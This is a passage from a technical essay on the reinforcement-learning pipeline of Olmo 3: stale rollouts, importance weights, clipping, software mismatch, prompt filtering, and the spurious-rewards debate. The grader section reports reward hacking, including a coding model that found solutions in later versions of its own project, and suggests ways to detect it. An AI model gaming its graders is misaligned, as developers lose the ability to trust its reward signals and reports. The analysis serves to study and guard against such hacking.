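| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.3 million examples, mostly with responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Only through the choice of mixture |
| DPO | 150,000 to 200,000 pairs, with Qwen3 32B's response preferred to that of the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B | Only through the choice of mixture |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts, with responses from Olmo 3 | Responses, and partly the choice of prompts |

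Before reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 learns from human writing and the outputs of other developers' models, so the theory for fixed data mostly applies. Those models don't change in response to Olmo 3, which makes them stable sources in Wu and colleagues' sense. There is still some feedback, because Olmo 3's developers trained test models on candidate data mixtures and kept the mixtures that worked best. This feedback would be hard to express as a distribution map.

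The same data can be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. Ai2 built the earlier OLMo 2's preference pairs on-policy, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that they are off-policy for every other model that trains on them. Olmo 3 Think's pairs are off-policy even for Olmo 3 Think, so squeezing is a concern during its preference training.

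In each reinforcement learning step, the 32-billion-parameter model answers 128 prompts eight times each. The algorithm is a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation or the KL penalty. If every response came from the current model, the average update would follow the gradient of a fixed expected reward, and the classical convergence theorem would apply, but several features of the pipeline prevent this.

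### Rollouts that lag behind the model

Olmo 3's responses can run to 32,768 tokens but average about 14,600. If the hardware waited for the longest response in every batch, up to 54% of the computation for generating text would go to waste. Ettinger and colleagues therefore generate responses and train at the same time. They also load new weights into the generating software in the middle of a response, which contributed to a fourfold speedup but means that a single response can contain tokens from several versions of the model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the settings allow generation to lag training by up to eight steps.

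The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by an importance weight w, its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The weights average 1, but if they vary a lot, a few responses dominate the update. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

It equals the number of responses if all weights are the same, and 1 if a single response has all the weight.

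The weights vary widely when responses are long. Suppose the log of the probability ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 14,600 tokens, log w then has a variance of 1.46. If log w is normally distributed, the effective sample size is e^(−1.46), or 23%, of the actual number of responses. With a standard deviation of 0.02 per token, it falls to 0.3%, or about 3 responses in a batch of 1,024.

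*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapsing effective sample size reliably predicts the rise in gradient variance on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Its method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline that minimises the variance. With these changes, training stayed stable with rollouts 128 steps old.

Olmo 3 instead corrects each token separately, which keeps the weights moderate but leaves a bias. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single token's ratio corrects for the change in that token's probability given the preceding text, but not for the change in the probability of reaching that text. Suppose the old model starts half its solutions with algebra and the current model starts 60% of them that way. After the correction, the later tokens of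 algebraic solutions still make up about half of the training signal, rather than 60%.

Theory for delayed rollouts is starting to appear. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses how the delay affects convergence and proves a result for its own GRPO variant, which limits the influence of large weights. It also tests the method in a simulation where longer responses are more out of date, as they would be in a real pipeline. Some systems discard the stalest rollouts, as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes. If those are mostly long solutions, discarding them biases training towards shorter solutions, even though the reward does not favour brevity.

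A developer can measure the lag by recording which version of the model produced each token and by tracking the effective sample size for whole responses. The average lag in steps is less informative because eight small updates may matter less than one large one.

### Clipping

Olmo 3 also uses clipping to limit how much a token's probability changes from one batch. Let r be the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once r exceeds 1.272, and one with a negative advantage stops once r falls below 0.8. For example, a token with a positive advantage that starts at 10% stops contributing at about 12.7%. Updates from other tokens can still change its probability through shared parameters, so clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves.

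With fresh rollouts and a single update per batch, r is 1 for every token and clipping has no effect. Clipping can affect training when rollouts are old or the developer splits a batch into several updates, as in the Olmo 3 Instruct run, which used four. The average update is then no longer the gradient of the expected reward, and the convergence theorem applies only if the update still points in a sufficiently similar direction to that gradient.

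*Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that fixed limits work poorly for asynchronous training because tight limits slow learning on most tokens, while loose ones let the stalest tokens move as far as reliable ones. It proposes tightening the limit only for tokens with a large mismatch.

To find out how much clipping matters, a developer can record the share of clipped tokens separately for positive and negative advantages. A more direct test is to compute the gradient on a large batch with and without clipping and measure the angle between the two.

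### When the sampling and training software disagree

Rollouts are slightly off-policy even when generation and training use identical weights, because the software that generates responses and the software that computes gradients assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces the difference to numerical precision, different low-level code for the same operation, and the order in which numbers are added.

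*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap for each sampled token as

δ = ln π_train(token) − ln π_rollout(token),

with the same weights and the same preceding text in both programs. This separates the software mismatch from the policy lag, because the full log-ratio between the current model in the training software and the old model in the sampling software is the sum of two parts. One is the change in the model as the training software measures it, and the other is δ.

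The mismatch can change during training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a numerical part that stays roughly constant from a part that changes as the model changes. A developer should therefore measure the mismatch repeatedly throughout the run.

Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter run multiplies each token's loss by π_train/π_rollout, capped at 2. If the sampling software gave a token a probability of 1% and the training software gives it 3%, the token gets a weight of 2 instead of 3. The cap limits the variance of the gradient estimate but adds a small bias.

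*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out that reweighting can correct the gradient but leaves a gap at deployment, because training optimises the model as the training software runs it, while users receive answers from the sampling software. The paper recommends running both programs in FP16, a 16-bit number format with finer precision than the more common BF16. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists other remedies, including matching the two programs' low-level code exactly. For models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, developers can also record which subnetworks are used during sampling and reuse those choices in training.

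Ettinger and colleagues first trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model without in-flight weight updates or the capped correction, which took about 15 days. A rerun with newer software took 6 days and performed about as well. The runs differed in several ways, but the comparison suggests that moderate lag and mismatch need not harm the final model.

### Prompts that depend on the success rate

Before training the 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight of its responses to each prompt and dropped the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. This changes the objective to the average reward on the remaining prompts. Eight samples give a rough estimate of the success rate, so the filter would drop a prompt with a true success rate of 50% about 14% of the time. The larger model started from the same filtered prompts, so its data depended partly on the smaller model's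 abilities.

Olmo 3's training pipeline also discards groups whose eight responses all earned the same reward, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient, so replacing them makes the average update larger while roughly preserving its direction. In the two-answer example, 83% of groups contain both right and wrong answers at p = 0.2, but only 8% do at p = 0.99. Refilling the batch therefore makes the update about 1.2 times as large at p = 0.2 and 13 times as large at p = 0.99. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, cancel some of this increase, but estimates of training time that assume a constant step size will still be too long for the late part of a run.

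Other developers keep changing the prompts as the model improves. A newsletter by Barber and Denain, from the research group Epoch AI, reports on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and companies that build training environments. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts at the start, and one suggested replacing tasks once it succeeds on about 70%. Under such a rule, the average reward can stay flat while the model improves substantially, because harder tasks keep replacing the solved ones. The model may also get worse at tasks that have left the training set. Regularly testing it on a fixed set of prompts that are never used for training would reveal both the improvement and any such decline.

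Online-to-batch guarantees also require fresh prompts, so they can't cover the extended 32-billion-parameter run. The run used 96,000 prompts in its first 750 steps, fewer than the 105,000 in the dataset. Extending it to 2,300 steps brought the total to more than 294,000, so many prompts must have come up several times.

Olmo 3 does not write its own training prompts. When a model does, the gradient of the expected reward has an additional term that makes high-reward prompts more likely. Including this term in the training code lets the model raise its reward by writing easier questions, but without it the update is no longer the gradient of the expected reward.

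### Graders that change or have flaws

Olmo 3's graders stay the same throughout training, which satisfies the theorem's condition that the reward function is fixed. A program compares mathematical answers, tests check code, other programs check whether a response followed its instructions, and Qwen3 32B judges general chat. The model can still learn to exploit flaws in these graders.

Ettinger and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off when they trained only on precise instructions. Higher scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, came with lower scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. Training on a mixture of tasks avoided this. Training on a single type of task also produced higher training rewards than training on the mixture, but not consistently better benchmark results, so training reward was a poor guide to overall quality.

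Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One example of such hacking was a coding model finding the solution in later versions of the same software project. Developers may need many attempts to fix a grader that allows this, and each fix changes the reward function. If they fix it during a run, the convergence guarantee restarts from that point with the new reward.

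Fixing a grader can also make the reward curve misleading. Suppose a model scores 60% under the old tests and 50% under the new ones, then reaches 58% under the new tests after more training. The recorded reward has fallen by 2 points even though the model has improved by 8. A developer who stores old rollouts can rescore them with the new grader to separate the two effects. Retraining a reward model calls for the same check. Rescoring cannot reveal an exploit that both graders accept, so it also helps to have people or an independent grader examine a random sample of high-scoring responses.

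### Random rewards that improved a model

Policy-gradient theory predicts that random rewards should not improve a model on average. If every response earns a reward with the same probability γ, the expected gradient is γE[∇ln π] = 0, although individual updates still move the model at random.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared different rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1. Rewarding answers at random, with probability γ = 0.5, raised it by 21.4. Other values of γ produced similar improvements, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. Llama and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, gained little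 from random rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Code appeared in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. If these two rates had stayed the same, an increase in code from 65% to 90% would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%. Even if every answer had contained code, accuracy would have been only 60.9%. The increase in code can therefore account for about 8 to 12 points of the 21-point gain. For the rest, the model must have become more accurate on answers with code, answers without it, or both.

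In the later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the spread of the habit to clipping. If positive and negative advantages of the same size are equally likely, their contributions cancel on average while r is between the clipping limits. Above the upper limit, only negative advantages contribute, so the average update lowers the token's probability. Below the lower limit, only positive advantages contribute, so the average update raises it.

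These two effects don't balance for common tokens. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token whose probability starts above 83% can never reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. Clipping can therefore only raise the probability of such a token, while it can raise or lower that of a rare one. As a result, random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already does with high confidence. If that behavior is correlated with correct answers, as writing code was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rises.

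Contamination is a competing explanation, because even uninformative training might bring out memorised answers if the benchmark was in the model's pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The contamination study, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), tested random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for a common wrong answer, and found that only correct rewards produced stable gains on a clean benchmark. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

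*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that retrieve memorised answers after such training. However, it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. A model that had learned to reason better would also get such questions right, so the paper assumes much of what it would need to show.

Other researchers doubt that clipping is strong enough to explain the gains from random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one study calculates that the bias is too small to provide a useful signal, attributes the gains to the model's strength, and finds gains outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes hurt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, underestimated the starting models, and that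 reinforcement learning should at least outperform prompting with a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting accuracy depended heavily on the prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt could raise it.

Contamination probably explains much of the MATH-500 gains, because the spurious rewards helped little on newer questions, but clipping may also have contributed. The studies used different prompts, clipping limits and models, so the size of each contribution is unknown. Researchers could test the clipping explanation by repeating the experiment with fresh rollouts and one update per batch. This keeps r at 1, so clipping never takes effect and any gains that remain must have another cause.

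Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's base model on random rewards as a check for contamination. Its benchmark scores stayed flat or fell, which they take as evidence that they had removed the test questions from the training data. This evidence is fairly weak. Random rewards might also have failed to raise scores because Olmo 3 had no useful habit to strengthen, or because the run made only one update per batch and clipping had little effect.

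### Why the guarantees do not combine

Each stage of the pipeline starts from the model the previous one produced, so its effect depends on what came before. In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the average benchmark score was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Developers also order the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) shows that Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, the reverse of Olmo 3.

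Choosing the model that scores best after one training stage can lead to a worse final model. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat data for DPO so that the preferred and rejected responses in a pair differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The filtering made the model's answers shorter, which lowered benchmark scores after DPO but raised them after reinforcement learning, possibly because shorter answers made better use of the limited response length.

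None of the theorems described so far covers a sequence like this. Each takes the starting model as given, and its guarantee usually does not meet the requirements of the theorem for the next stage. For example, the theorem on imitation bounds the average distance between the model and its teacher. Reinforcement learning needs good coverage on every prompt it is meant to improve, but the average distance can be small even when the model has no coverage on a few prompts. Policy-gradient theorems guarantee a small gradient or a high average reward, and neither ensures enough diversity at the start of a later stage.

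To combine guarantees, one would need a measure of error that makes sense at every stage. Let dₖ be the error after stage k, eₖ the error that the stage would add to a perfect starting model, and sₖ the factor by which it can magnify errors already present. Then

dₖ ≤ sₖdₖ₋₁ + eₖ.

If three stages each add an error of 0.01 and halve earlier errors, the total error is at most 0.0175, but if each stage triples earlier errors, the bound rises to 0.13. When the contraction theorem applies, the factor multiplying earlier errors in a round of retraining is ρ. For policy gradients, nobody has a useful general bound on this factor, and Mei and colleagues' three-output example suggests it can be large.

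Coverage would need a similar bound. If each of three stages can make a good output up to ten times rarer, its probability could fall from 1% to 0.001%, and the number of samples needed to find it with 95% confidence would rise from about 300 to 300,000. The guarantees' failure probabilities also add up, so three guarantees with 95% confidence each give only 85% confidence that all of them hold.

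Human choices between stages complicate this. Ettinger and colleagues compared several learning rates, merged two fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, and chose some checkpoints partly by trying them out informally. A guarantee for one training run does not cover a model chosen because it looked best among several runs, or a model made by averaging two others. A developer could either prove a bound that holds for all candidates at once or test the chosen model on fresh data.

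The training stages can also form a loop. Barber and Denain report that labs use successful reinforcement learning attempts as training examples in midtraining. If those examples are used to train the next generation of models, the whole pipeline becomes one round of filtered retraining, with human data mixed in. The filter consists of all the graders and all the choices the developers made.

Until someone proves a combined guarantee, a developer can measure the relevant condition before each new training stage. For example, before reinforcement learning, the developer can check how many prompts the DPO model can solve within the planned number of samples.

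### Which assumptions hold

The table applies the main tools to Olmo 3 Think. Most of the outsider's checks require only the published settings, data and checkpoints.

| Tool | Main assumption | Does it hold? | What an outsider could check | What the developer could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction test for repeated retraining | Strongly convex loss and weak feedback | No | Whether changes in logits shrink between successive checkpoints | Whether runs from different starting models converge |
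| Real-data calculation for model collapse | Repeated rounds with a known share of fresh real data | Only partly, since the shares are known but there is no repeated loop | How much of the published data models wrote | Fitting error on a large sample from a known model |
| Reweighting formula for filters | The new model fits the filtered outputs exactly | Not directly, since the filtered examples come from other models | Whether a trait is as common in the trained model as in the filtered data | The same comparison on the model's own filtered outputs |
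| Policy-gradient convergence theorem | Unbiased gradients of a fixed, smooth objective | Only approximately | Settings for lag, clipping and updates per batch | Effective sample size, clipped share and δ |
| GRPO success-rate recursion | KL penalty and division by the standard deviation | No, Olmo 3 uses neither | Published training settings | Success rate on each prompt over time |
| Influence formula for shared parameters | Small steps and a stable kernel | Unknown | Effect of the same small update at several checkpoints | The same test during the run |
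| Coverage bounds | The starting model sometimes produces good outputs | Varies by prompt | pass@k of the DPO checkpoint | Share of groups with at least one success |
| Online-to-batch guarantee | Fresh prompts and a record of every attempt | Not for the extended 32-billion-parameter run | Number of prompts used compared with the size of the dataset | Results for all attempts, including discarded groups |
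| Price equation | Samples from both models and, for selection alone, a fixed scoring method | Yes | Trait scores for samples from two checkpoints | The same scores after each update |
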